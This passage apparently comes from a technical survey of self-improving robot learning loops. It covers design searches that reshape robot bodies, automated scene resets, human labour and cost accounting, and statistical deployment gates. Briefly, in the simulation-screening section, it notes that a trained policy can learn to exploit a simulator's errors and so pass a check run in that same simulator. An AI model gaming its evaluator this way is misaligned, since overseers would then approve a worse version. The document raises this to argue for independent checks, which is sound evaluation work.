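The VLA needed many demonstrations. On RoboLab, it scored 20.8% on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% on those with at least 300. When someone moved the camera, the VLA kept a 69% success rate, while the control programs fell to 9%. The agents tended to concentrate on the training process and ignore the robot. They looked at an attempt by the policy they were training in only 10 of 40 inspected sessions.

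#### When an agent chooses the luckiest result

An agent that tries dozens of training recipes can easily mistake a lucky test result for progress. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) shows this with AgenticRobotics, a system that improves policies in simulation. In this system, a controlling agent runs a fixed evaluation and separate worker agents make the edits.

The system started with a small VLA that had a reported success rate of 55%, and tried to raise it above 70%. After an early change, the policy succeeded in 63% of 100 attempts. No later change beat that result in 27 completed rounds. But when Yu tested the same policy over 1,200 attempts, it succeeded only 56.5% of the time.

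Chance can easily produce a gap of this size. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a success rate measured over $n$ attempts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.565$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is about 5 points, so scores from 47% to 66% would be unremarkable. In Yu's simulations, the best of 27 such scores is on average 9.8 points above the true rate.

In a separate test on eight saved versions from one training run, the last version had a 60.0% success rate on held-out tasks. The versions chosen by AgenticRobotics' rules averaged between 50.0% and 53.9%. The policy improved steadily during this run, which favours the last version, so the result might reverse if training went wrong near the end.

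ENPIRE's progress chart has the same weakness, because it tracks the best success rate each agent has measured so far. The run of 50 successes is a stricter final test, but it uses the agents' own resets, which can make practice too easy.

SEAR tested this problem on a real two-armed robot, where agents practised with control programs until they succeeded ten times in a row. Six practice runs reached that target. The researchers then tested each finished program in ten new scenes. Only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in just four each. On Push-T, the resets one agent wrote rarely produced difficult starting positions. Only 10 of its 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

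ENPIRE's resets vary the starting positions, and on GPU insertion the range was wider than in earlier work. Still, a final test that starts from positions people choose and records the first-try success rate would give a better idea of how its policies perform outside the loop that trained them.

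## Loops that change the body

ENPIRE's agents could rewrite the training program, but each station kept the same two arms. No training program can make an 8 cm gripper close around a 10 cm box, and for failures like that the remedy is a different body. Claims that a robot redesigns itself often run together four activities:

- updating the robot's internal model of its own body
- searching for a better design in simulation
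- building the design that wins
- having a robot physically alter itself or make another robot

A robot can do a great deal of the first two without any change to its hardware.

### The robot's model of its own body

If a collision bends a 40 cm section of a robot arm by 5 degrees, the tip ends up about 3.5 cm from where the software calculates it to be, and the arm will miss small objects. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes two ways a robot can adapt to such damage. In self-modelling, the robot moves, observes the result and updates a model of how its body behaves, which ordinary control methods can then use. In control adaptation, it searches directly for a policy that works, without establishing what has changed. Self-modelling can require a lot of data, but it copes with larger changes than control adaptation, which often relies on the damaged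 robot still resembling the simulation made before the damage.

*Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019) describes an early example by Josh Bongard and colleagues, a robot that revised its self-model until the model matched its damaged body. It could then rehearse movements in the model and discard dangerous ones before trying them. Newer systems learn the model from camera images, but when *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) repeated one such method in cluttered, colourful scenes, the method could no longer separate the robot from the background.

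A better self-model is a change to the learner. The arm is still bent.

### Why each body needs its own controller

A policy outputs commands for particular joints, so a policy for four legs can't simply run a robot with six. Even if the joints match, longer legs need different movements. A search over bodies therefore has to train a controller for every candidate before it can compare them fairly.

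Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, search over rewards as well:

$$\theta^*, R^* = \arg\max_{\theta,\,R}\; F(\pi_{\theta,R})$$

Here $\theta$ is the body, $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\theta,R}$ is the policy that results from training that body with that reward, and $F$ measures performance. Their experiment with two versions of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", shows why the reward matters. The figures are distances travelled:

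| | Reward for rolling | Reward for jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 108.8 | 37.4 |
| Long legs | 5.1 | 59.9 |

A search that used only the jumping reward would reject the short-legged body, which travels farthest of all when it rolls.

RoboMoRe works in four steps:

1. A language model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, receives a description of the robot with the dimensions blanked out. It fills them in 25 times, with instructions to make each body unlike the earlier ones.
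2. It writes five different reward functions in the same way.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for each of the 125 pairs.
4. The best 5% of pairs go on to refinement. The language model revises the body and the reward in turn, and the system trains a new policy each time and keeps the revision if the score rises.

Training one policy takes about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores and a graphics card, so training 125 takes about 31 hours on one machine, for one task and before any refinement. For soft robots, where training a single body can take more than a day, the same search would take months. Fang and colleagues noticed that bodies that did badly with the standard reward rarely did well with another, so testing each body once could eliminate many of them early. The search in *ECo-MoE* (2026) had been testing several copies of every design. Testing one copy of each halved the computing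 and gave nearly the same performance.

The robots in *RoboMoRe* scored far higher than the standard human designs on all eight tasks, but the score is performance divided by the robot's volume. On the Half-Cheetah task, RoboMoRe's design covered 136 units of distance and the human design covered 254, yet RoboMoRe's scored 41 times as high because its body had about 1/77 of the volume. The human design also went farther on the Walker task, but RoboMoRe's designs had better raw performance on the other six.

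Nobody built any of these robots, and a very thin leg that works in a rigid-body simulation might snap in reality. The researchers chose the efficiency formula and the basic layout. The ant, for example, always has four legs, and the language model sets ten of its dimensions.

### Keeping what a design search learns

A design search may test hundreds of bodies, keep only the best one, and lose what the failures revealed. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Robotist, a system that records those lessons and uses them in later searches. It designs soft robots in a two-dimensional simulator where a body is a grid of cells. Each cell is empty, rigid, soft, or an actuator that expands and contracts horizontally or vertically.

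The lessons form a library of design skills. One skill, the "portal frame", describes an arch that carries load around the actuators. It comes with rules about what helps and what fails, and the test results behind them. In each round, GPT-5.5 produces 15 new designs by editing good existing bodies to follow skills from the library, and random mutation produces another 10. The system trains a controller for each body and scores it. GPT-5.5 then adds skills for structures that recur, revises the rules and merges duplicates.

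The system draws a skill with a probability proportional to

$$w_s = \frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} \text{clip}(g_i/\delta_{\max},\,0,\,1)}{2+n_s}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of times the system has used the skill, $g_i$ is how much the new body improved on its parent the $i$-th time, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the gain needed for full credit. "Clip" keeps each term between 0 and 1. A new skill starts with a weight of 0.5. If its first four uses get credits of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, its weight falls to 2.5/6, or about 0.42, and the system draws it less often.

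To test whether the knowledge carries over, Wang and colleagues moved the library from a 5 × 5 grid to a 10 × 10 grid. Each search there tested 1,000 bodies and trained each for 512,000 steps, or 512 million steps in all. They compared it with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random mutation and selection. In one version GPT-5.5 also saw the best small body from the earlier search:

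| Task | Genetic algorithm | Library only | Library and small body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 9.31 | 9.72 | 10.98 |
| BridgeWalker | 2.46 | 2.33 | 3.69 |
| Balancer | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Carrier | 1.38 | 5.69 | 7.22 |
| Climber | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Jumper | 5.94 | 7.24 | 6.83 |
| Pusher | 8.47 | 8.36 | 8.83 |

The library alone beat the genetic algorithm on three tasks and did slightly worse on four, so the written rules account for only part of the benefit. The large gain on Carrier, where the robot has to transport an object, probably comes partly from a bad run of the genetic algorithm, whose best 5 × 5 body scored 3.41 when the researchers simply enlarged it. The genetic algorithm also had no language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 would have designed bodies without a library.

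The library is part of the improver, because it guides the choice of the next body and no robot uses it to move. GPT-5.5's weights, the training procedure and the types of cell stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues warn against treating rules from a two-dimensional simulation as ready for hardware.

### Building the winning design

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, moved from simulation to hardware. Their search could give a robot up to five appendages and 25 joints, in almost any shape, for tasks such as rotating an object or picking it up. Before training, the software rejected designs in which the motors didn't fit. It then trained a policy from scratch for each remaining design that could start in a workable pose. For the best designs, it produced printable parts with cavities for the motors and channels for the cables. The researchers printed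 the parts and screwed in the motors.

The best rotating design, with two finger-like appendages, turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation. The physical version averaged 1.39 radians per second on new objects, almost twice the speed of the best earlier design. Another design, with four appendages, turned real cubes even faster but failed with every other test object. A third robot, tested on 24 new objects, picked them up in about eight of ten attempts on average but never succeeded with the heaviest, a 687 g salt container.

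Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University, which made these robots, had taken the same approach with a walking robot in 2023. An algorithm designed the body and people built it. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later modular robots, which can keep moving after losing parts. In Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), Kriegman calls them the first robots to "set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer".

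#### Sending real failures back to the designer

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used the results of real tests to inform the next design. Four coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, designed small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap and a rope. They built the designs from standard snap-together parts, motors and one custom 3D-printed part. Each body had its own program of timed motor commands, which avoids training a controller but leaves the robot unable to react to anything that happens on the course.

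The first simulator used public data about the parts. The researchers built 15 designs that had passed in it, and none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Opus 5.5 then requested measurements, such as how much load a joint holds before it gives way. One type of pin turned out to hold 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. The agent also adjusted the simulator to match videos of the real runs. After that, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. The rate ranged from 77% at the easiest of three levels to 42% at the hardest.

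Each real failure at the two easier levels went back to the agent that had designed the robot:

1. The agent compared the video with the simulation and recorded where they diverged.
2. It could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator. An automatic check accepted the change only if the failed design now failed in simulation too.
3. It produced a new design, which had to pass at least three of five simulations under slightly different conditions.
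4. The researchers built the new robot and tested it.

One round cut failures from 18 to 5 and raised the share of simulated passes that worked in reality from 73% to 93%. The redesigned robots faced the same obstacle they had failed on and needed only one success in up to three tries, so these results measure recovery from a known failure. Nehme and colleagues also didn't separate the effects of correcting the simulator and seeing the video.

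People built all 135 robots, and assembling, repairing and testing them took an estimated 240 hours. The typical successful design had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to put together, partly because the agents used 2.6 times as many pieces as the design with the fewest pieces for the same task. The score did not reward robots that were easy to build. Assembly time also limits how quickly such a loop can repeat, however fast the designer works.

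### Robots that alter or make robots

In 2015, Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida used a robot arm to assemble a succession of small robots and test how they moved. The arm did the fabrication that people did in *RoboBuilder*, but it changed the bodies of other robots, not its own.

Some robots can alter their own bodies, within limits people built in. *Exploring Mechanically Self-Reconfiguring Robots for Autonomous Design* (2018) presents a four-legged robot that can change the length of its legs, which lets researchers compare bodies on real hardware without rebuilding anything. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) describes a robot that tightens its own screws and attaches hooks to itself so that it can carry more bags. In *Robots that redesign themselves through kinematic self-destruction* (Yu and Kriegman, 2026), the robot starts with more modules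 than it needs, which people have glued together. It breaks off the surplus and walks away on the rest, but it can't add parts.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University that can add parts to themselves. They are made of Truss Links, motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 cm and have magnets at both ends. Six links joined into two flat shapes, which combined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a slope. Its steps were shorter, at 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27, but it moved faster because each step took 16 seconds instead of 36.

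Columbia Engineering's *Robots grow consuming other robots* reports that the robots "further improved themselves by integrating new parts". But in all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. To fold into a tetrahedron, the links also needed a ledge and an obstacle that the researchers had put in place. The researchers adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned to steer, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the links formed the flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron 44.3% of the time, but never the tetrahedron itself. Wyder and colleagues argue that longer runs would eventually produce one, which is plausible but untested.

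Under the operator's control, a robot dropped a link that had lost power and replaced it with another from the ground. The operator also used a robot to lift a flat arrangement of links so that the links could close into a second tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts after the final change to the set-up.

A humanoid on its maker's production line would be another case of a robot making robots. If it fastens parts from an engineer's drawing, it affects how many robots the factory makes but not their design. It would take part in a design loop only if its work changed the drawing, for example if its repeated trouble with one joint led to a joint that is easier to assemble. Even then, it would matter whether the robot or an engineer proposed the new joint.

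In the built cases, people kept control of the objective even when software designed the body or a machine assembled it:

| Case | Who made the body | Who chose the objective | Who decided what to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 2015 | The arm | Researchers | The search procedure |
| Walking robot, 2023 | People | Researchers | Researchers |
| Evolved manipulators | Researchers, from automatic blueprints | Researchers | Researchers |
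| RoboBuilder | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers' rule: build whatever passes a task in simulation |
| Truss Links | The links, under an operator's control | Researchers | Researchers and the operator |

All of these were decisions to run an experiment. A humanoid at work would need a stricter check on a new body, and Nguyen and colleagues find that current safeguards largely overlook changes to a robot's body.

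## Who closes the loop

People built, repaired and tested RoboBuilder's robots, which a description of its coding agents alone would leave out. Most loops described as autonomous depend on some human work of this kind. A reader can find it by asking who did each of eight jobs, how often and for how long: setting the goal, demonstrating the task, judging success, resetting the scene, correcting the robot's movements, repairing broken parts, watching for danger, and limiting the time and number of attempts.

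Han and colleagues point out that removing one kind of human work doesn't remove the others, and that the amount of each kind grows differently as a fleet or its list of tasks gets bigger. A person may need to demonstrate a task only before practice begins, but resetting the scene by hand may be necessary after every attempt, and someone who watches for danger is busy for as long as the robot runs.

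The table shows who or what did each job in five systems. "Unclear" does not mean that nobody did it.

| Job | RoboCat | RECAP | Learning While Deploying | ENPIRE | RoboEvo² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, or the system itself in one simulated test |
| Demonstrating | People | People | People | Unclear | Existing demonstrations, then the harness |
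| Judging practice | Classifier trained on human labels | People, with a value model for single actions | Unclear | Program written by an agent and tested on labelled recordings | Benchmark in simulation, unclear on the real robot |
| Resetting | Often a policy that undoes the task | People | Unclear | Program written by an agent | Simulator, or an operator after failures on the real robot |
| Correcting | No such step | Experts | Operators | Agents, between attempts | Coding agent |
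| Repairing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Watching for danger | Unclear | Unclear | Operators | Limits on force and movement, human role unclear | Unclear |
| Setting the budget | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

Software now does much of the judging, resetting and correcting that people used to do, but people still set the budget in all five systems, which is enough to make them all human-bounded. Repair is the hardest job to trace, even though robots that practise for hours wear out parts.

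Some of the software entries also rest on earlier human work. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, RoboCat's success classifier was trained on crowd-sourced labels. Liu and colleagues write that RoboEvo² improves in simulation "without additional human demonstrations", but the policy started from demonstrations, and the coding agent can study one when it looks for a repair.

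### Teaching a robot to reset the scene

Resetting was an early target for automation because a robot that is waiting for a person learns nothing. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies in simulation, one to do a task and one to return everything to the start. The second policy also had a veto. Before each action $a$ in situation $s$, the system checked whether

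$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is its estimated chance of getting back to the start after that action. Suppose a robot is about to push a puck toward the edge of a table, and the estimated chance of recovering the puck is 30%. That is below a $Q_{\min}$ of 40%, so the system blocks the push and the reset policy takes over. The system requests a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

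On a puck-pushing task, this method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated runner near a cliff, it performed better than ordinary training with about a tenth as many. It still needed some manual resets because the estimates can be wrong early in training, before the reset policy has much experience.

In another test, resetting also helped a simulated robot learn to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, the robot kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, since that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below the cup. The version with a reset policy kept returning to the start and learned the task.

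#### MEDAL++

In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a real Franka arm with a method called MEDAL++. For each task, people gave 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it. The arm then alternated between a forward and a backward policy, switching after a fixed number of steps.

No person scored the practice. Each policy had a classifier that estimated the probability $C(s)$ that a situation $s$ came from that policy's target set, and the reward was

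$$r(s) = -\log(1-C(s))$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.30. The forward policy's targets were the last moments of the demonstrations, when the task was complete. The backward policy's targets included all the earlier moments, so it could leave a cloth anywhere an expert might have had it on the way to the hook and didn't have to restore one exact starting position.

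This variety probably helped. When the arm had to grasp a cube from positions outside the demonstrations, a policy that only copied the demonstrations succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 82% after practice. Success at hanging a cloth rose from 26% to 62%, and at inserting a soft peg from 4% to 52%. Sharma and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best, which favours lucky results, but the gaps over 50 trials are too large to be luck alone.

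Each task took 10 to 30 hours of practice. People reset the scene during the first 30 minutes to provide variety, then about once an hour on average, and left the robot unattended for several hours. The later resets still mattered because the arm could get stuck repeating unhelpful movements, even in situations it could physically have escaped.

The FIND arm also practised tasks that undo each other, but it needed someone to rearrange its table about five times an hour, or once in 15 attempts. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that MEDAL++ is the better method. MEDAL++ also used 100 demonstrations for each task, half of them only to teach the reset.

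#### RoboClaw

*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs each action with a learned reset on a two-armed AGIBOT robot. For example, after one policy puts a tube of primer in a drawer, a second policy takes it out. A model that reads images and text determines when each step is complete and which policy runs next. It can also retry a step, switch to another policy or call a person.

The researchers designed the resets to be easier than the tasks. On four tasks at a dressing table, the resets succeeded in 36 to 43 of 50 trials per task, or 78% overall. If every failed reset required a person, someone would step in about once every four or five resets. Retries should make the real rate lower, but Li and colleagues give only relative figures for human effort.

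The RoboClaw paper compares its system with people demonstrating every attempt and resetting the scene by hand. For the same amount of data, the manual method took 2.16 times as much human time and 8.04 times as many interventions. The first ratio matches the 53.7% saving in the abstract, since $1-1/2.16 \approx 0.537$. Interventions fell further, by 88%, perhaps because people still had to spend time giving the initial demonstrations.

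Over five rounds of data collection, the robot's successes at placing a bottle of lotion rose from 21 to 43 out of 50, and its successes at inserting a lipstick in a narrow slot rose from 2 to 23. Li and colleagues also trained the robot on people's interventions after failed attempts, so its own practice may not account for the whole gain.

Failures differ in how much help they require. If the gripper misses a bottle, the robot can try again as long as the bottle stays upright, but it needs a separate recovery skill if the bottle falls over. In early rounds, people often restored the scene after such falls. RoboClaw gradually added recovery policies that could do this instead.

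#### Planning and checking a reset

A task with several steps has to be undone in the right order, so *RADAR* (2026) has a model plan the reset by reversing the steps. If the robot put an apple in a drawer and closed it, the robot must open the drawer before taking out the apple. *RADAR* calls the process "human-out-of-the-loop", but even with a correct plan, the robot can't retrieve an apple that has rolled out of reach.

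Something also has to confirm that the reset worked. In *Recova* (2026), a monitoring system checks for problems every 10 seconds and limits each recovery attempt to 50 seconds. It accepts any arrangement equivalent to the original, so objects needn't return to their exact positions. A human operator can still relabel a recording before the system saves it, which keeps recoveries separate from attempts at the task.

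Some tasks can't be undone between attempts. A robot can pull a pin back out of a hole, but in ENPIRE's zip tie task, it can't rejoin a tie it has cut. To keep practicing, it needs a supply of new ties and someone or something to put them in place.

### Counting the cost

A single efficiency figure can hide work that has moved from a robot to a person. Han and colleagues therefore propose a cost vector, a list of resources with a separate limit for each:

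$$b = (n_s,\; t_r,\; c_t,\; c_v,\; t_h,\; e,\; n_r)$$

In order, the entries are the number of recorded steps, robot time, computing for training, computing for checking results, human time, energy and the number of resets. In a fair comparison, two methods have the same limit on each entry, and the results include how much of each they used. The totals should include failed trials, rejected updates and maintenance. Resources used to develop a method should be reported separately from those used each time it is applied later.

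Human time is only one entry, although Han and colleagues stress that different kinds of human work aren't interchangeable. It is more informative to divide it by job:

$$t_h = W + \sum_j n_j m_j$$

Here $W$ is time spent only watching, $n_j$ is the number of times people did job $j$, and $m_j$ is the minutes it took each time. In this invented example, two methods produce equally good policies:

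| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice attempts, 1 minute each | 1,000 | 400 |
| Demonstrations, 2 minutes each | 20 | 60 |
| Corrections, 1 minute each | 0 | 40 |
| Manual resets, 3 minutes each | 20 | 8 |
| Human minutes, without watching | 100 | 184 |

Method B needs 60% fewer robot attempts, which a paper could fairly report as better sample efficiency. But it also needs 84% more human work. It saves 600 minutes of robot practice and adds 84 minutes of human time, so it is cheaper only if a minute of human time costs less than about seven minutes of robot time.

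The result changes if someone must watch every attempt. That adds 1,000 minutes to method A and 400 to method B, for totals of 1,100 and 584. Method B then uses less of both resources. If one person can watch eight robots at once, the watching time per robot falls to an eighth, and the totals are almost equal at 225 and 234 minutes. We can't tell which method needs less human time from a count of interventions unless we also know whether someone had to stay nearby.

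To combine the entries into a single price, researchers need exchange rates between them, and those rates depend on local wages and equipment. Han and colleagues ask researchers who combine the entries to state their rates and show how the price changes with different rates.

### The coach in CoachSI

The language coach in *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an existing model rather than a person. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads images and text, and its weights stay frozen. It helps a simulated kitchen robot that can do the separate steps of a long task but often stops partway through.

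At regular intervals, the coach looks at the camera images and picks the next unfinished step, such as turning on a burner, from a prepared list. The robot's policy receives that step as its instruction instead of the full task and produces all the movements itself. The system keeps the successful attempts and replaces the step-by-step instructions in the recordings with the original task. After training on these recordings, the policy works without the coach.

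Tao and colleagues compared training on coached attempts with two alternatives that used the same amount of data:

| Data added for each task | Success without a coach (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4 |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9 |
| Successes coached from camera images | 56.8 |
| Successes coached from a description of the simulator's state | 59.3 |

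The paper's abstract leads with the 59.3% result, but the 56.8% result is more relevant to a real robot, which can't read a kitchen's exact state from a simulator. Keeping the camera-based coach on during the test, without further training, lowered success to 41.9%. The coach rescued some attempts but interrupted others that would have succeeded.

Tao and colleagues also tested a policy that had already stalled. When a rule with access to the simulator gave it the right next step as an instruction, the policy completed that step 4.6 times as often as with the original instruction. The gain was only 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%. Most stalled attempts therefore stayed stalled, although the paper describes the new instruction as resolving the problem.

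CoachSI removes the need for a person to correct the robot during practice. But human demonstrations still made up 80% of the samples in the final training, and the simulator judged success and supplied the starting scenes. On a real robot, the coach could still name the next step, but people or other software would have to judge the result and reset the kitchen.

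## Testing a new version before it is deployed

In an improvement loop, deciding whether to keep a version for the next round of training is easy to confuse with deciding whether to let it work near people. A policy that fails in CoachSI's simulated kitchen breaks nothing, but in a real kitchen it could scald someone, so a higher training score is not enough reason to install it there.

An automatic rule is often good enough for the training decision, because a later round can correct a mistake. RoboEvo²'s comparison of old and new versions is one such rule. *RoboRSI* (2026) describes another, for robot skills written as code. The system tests a revised skill in an isolated copy of its library. To enter the real library, the skill must succeed in the simulator from at least two declared starting conditions and be approved by what *RoboRSI* calls the Manager. On the physical robot, the evidence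 is a replay of its four latest suitable runs.

Most of the systems that *Towards Agentic Robots* compares also use rollout scores, replays or similar checks to decide whether to keep a change. *HexaShell* (2026) is stricter in one respect, because a person reviews every skill its AI agent drafts. But these skills are mostly a page of written guidance, and reading the guidance doesn't show how the robot will behave when following it.

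### The steps of a deployment gate

A gate for a robot at work needs more than a score and a review:

1. **Freeze the candidate.** Engineers save its weights, code, memory and settings as one numbered version and change nothing during the tests.
2. **Compare it with the version in use.** Both versions attempt the new skill and the old ones under the same conditions.
3. **Check the safety limits.** Testers create situations in which the robot should slow down, stop or refuse.
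4. **Release it to a few robots.** The rest of the fleet keeps the old version.
5. **Watch those robots.** Someone compares failures, human interventions and near misses with limits that the engineers chose in advance.
6. **Roll back if needed.** If the robots exceed a limit, they return to the old version.

Testing starts with freezing the version, because a test result applies only to the version tested. A fleet that receives new weights every 50 training steps, as AGIBOT's did in its experiment, has no fixed version to test.

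The test cases should be new as well. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a language model writes robot skills, and the researchers freeze them before drawing the object layouts for the test, so the model can't adjust a skill to suit the layouts. If engineers use the test failures to repair a skill, those layouts are no longer new. They are still useful for checking that the fault doesn't return, but the next candidate also needs new ones. Han and colleagues propose a hidden test of frozen candidates for the same purpose.

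Safety limits need their own tests because a dropped towel and a crushed finger each count as one failure in an average success rate. Dangerous situations may also be too rare to appear in ordinary trials, but testers can create them deliberately, for example by putting a dummy hand in the robot's path 100 times.

Rolling back an update is harder on a robot than on a phone because the robot's hardware may have changed too. If a technician fitted a wider gripper along with the update, restoring the old policy would pair it with a gripper it was never tested on. Engineers therefore need a record of the hardware and calibration that belong with each software version.

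### How many trials are enough

In *Learning while Deploying*, freezer restocking went from 92% to 97% with online practice. To tell two such success rates apart, the number of trials needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.92, $p_2$ is 0.97 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.945. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The test therefore needs about 325 trials per version, or 650 in all. At two minutes each, they take nearly 22 hours of robot time for one skill. With 50 trials per version, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five.

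Starting both versions from the same positions can reduce the number of trials needed. In the best case, where the new version succeeds from every position where the old one does, about 155 trials of each would be enough.

The same arithmetic applies when a skill gets worse. If a new version has dropped from 97% to 92% on an old skill, 50 trials will usually show no significant difference, so finding none is weak evidence that the skill was preserved. Testing many skills also makes false alarms more likely. If 20 skills are unchanged and each is tested separately at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It therefore makes sense to repeat any test that shows a significant drop, using fresh trials, before rejecting the new version.

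A perfect score can also hide a good deal. ENPIRE's target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. The highest failure rate $f$ that is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-f)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A robot that succeeds in all 50 test attempts could still fail up to about 5.8% of the time, at 95% confidence. Two successes in two tries, the minimum in *RoboRSI*, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. These figures assume independent trials under the conditions of the real job, so 50 attempts from nearly the same starting position are weaker evidence.

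In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, the model produced skills that passed the exam on four of seven simulated tasks. Safety stops prevented passes on the other three, but the stops were so rare that 100 test episodes could barely measure them. A stop that occurs in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 100. Giving the model more episodes during development did not eliminate the stops.

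The main reason to release a new version to a few robots first is to find rare faults that earlier tests missed. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a 300-trial test. Five robots that each make 200 attempts a day would encounter it about seven times in a week. The trial period exposes people to these faults, so someone should be close enough to intervene.

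### Screening in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight and reject bad candidates before they reach a robot. SIMPLER does this with simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tuned the simulated arms until they moved much like the real ones when given the same recorded commands. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and copied the surfaces of real objects onto the simulated ones.

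SIMPLER aims to put policies in the right order, not to predict exact success rates. Li and colleagues measure its mistakes with the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot w_{ij}$$

$N$ is the number of policies, $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For example, if three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on the real robot and the simulator swaps only the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps only the first two, the MMRV is about 0.13. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same in both cases.

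Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over about 1,500 test episodes. They still describe the simulator as an imperfect proxy and do not want it to replace tests on real robots.

WorldGym replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), a policy chooses actions, the world model generates video of what would follow, and GPT-4o judges from the video whether the task succeeded. The method ranked policies in the right order, but it underestimated the success of actions from the policy that had supplied its training data and overestimated the success of unfamiliar actions. The model also had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects.

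#### When policies train in the simulator that tests them

The policies in these two studies had not trained in the simulators that tested them. Training in a simulator can make its scores less reliable, because a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as in the earlier example of pushing a peg at an angle. A simulator that misjudges every policy by a similar amount still ranks them correctly. But if it overrates the policy that trained in it, a deployment check based on its scores could approve the worse version.

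WorldGym's bias makes this more worrying because a newly trained policy is likely to try unfamiliar actions, which the model overrates.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained copies of one policy in SIMPLER and in WorldGym, then tested them on real robots:

| Success on the real robot (%) | Starting policy | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
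| Close a drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

Unlike the WorldGym policy, the SIMPLER policy had practised these four tasks, in digital copies. Sharma and colleagues describe its transfer to the real robot as poor, although it improved on three tasks. The comparison shows that practice in a simulator with a good record for testing policies can leave a policy weak on the real task, though it doesn't directly measure how much the gap between simulated and real scores grew.

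Sharma and colleagues also ran their trained policies in WorldGym before the hardware tests, partly to make sure they were safe to try. That check was not independent, because if a policy had learned to exploit an error in the world model, a test in the same model would probably not reveal it.

A gate should therefore use a simulator that played no part in training, and compare its scores with new real trials as the policies change. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) provides a benchmark of paired real and generated attempts for this comparison. It found that the most realistic-looking world models were not necessarily the most accurate for evaluating policies, and that reliable evaluation still depended heavily on real robots. The software that judges the videos also needs checking. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which uses WorldGym's tasks, first tested its judge, Claude Opus 5.5,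 on 48 real attempts that people had labelled.

### RegenHarness

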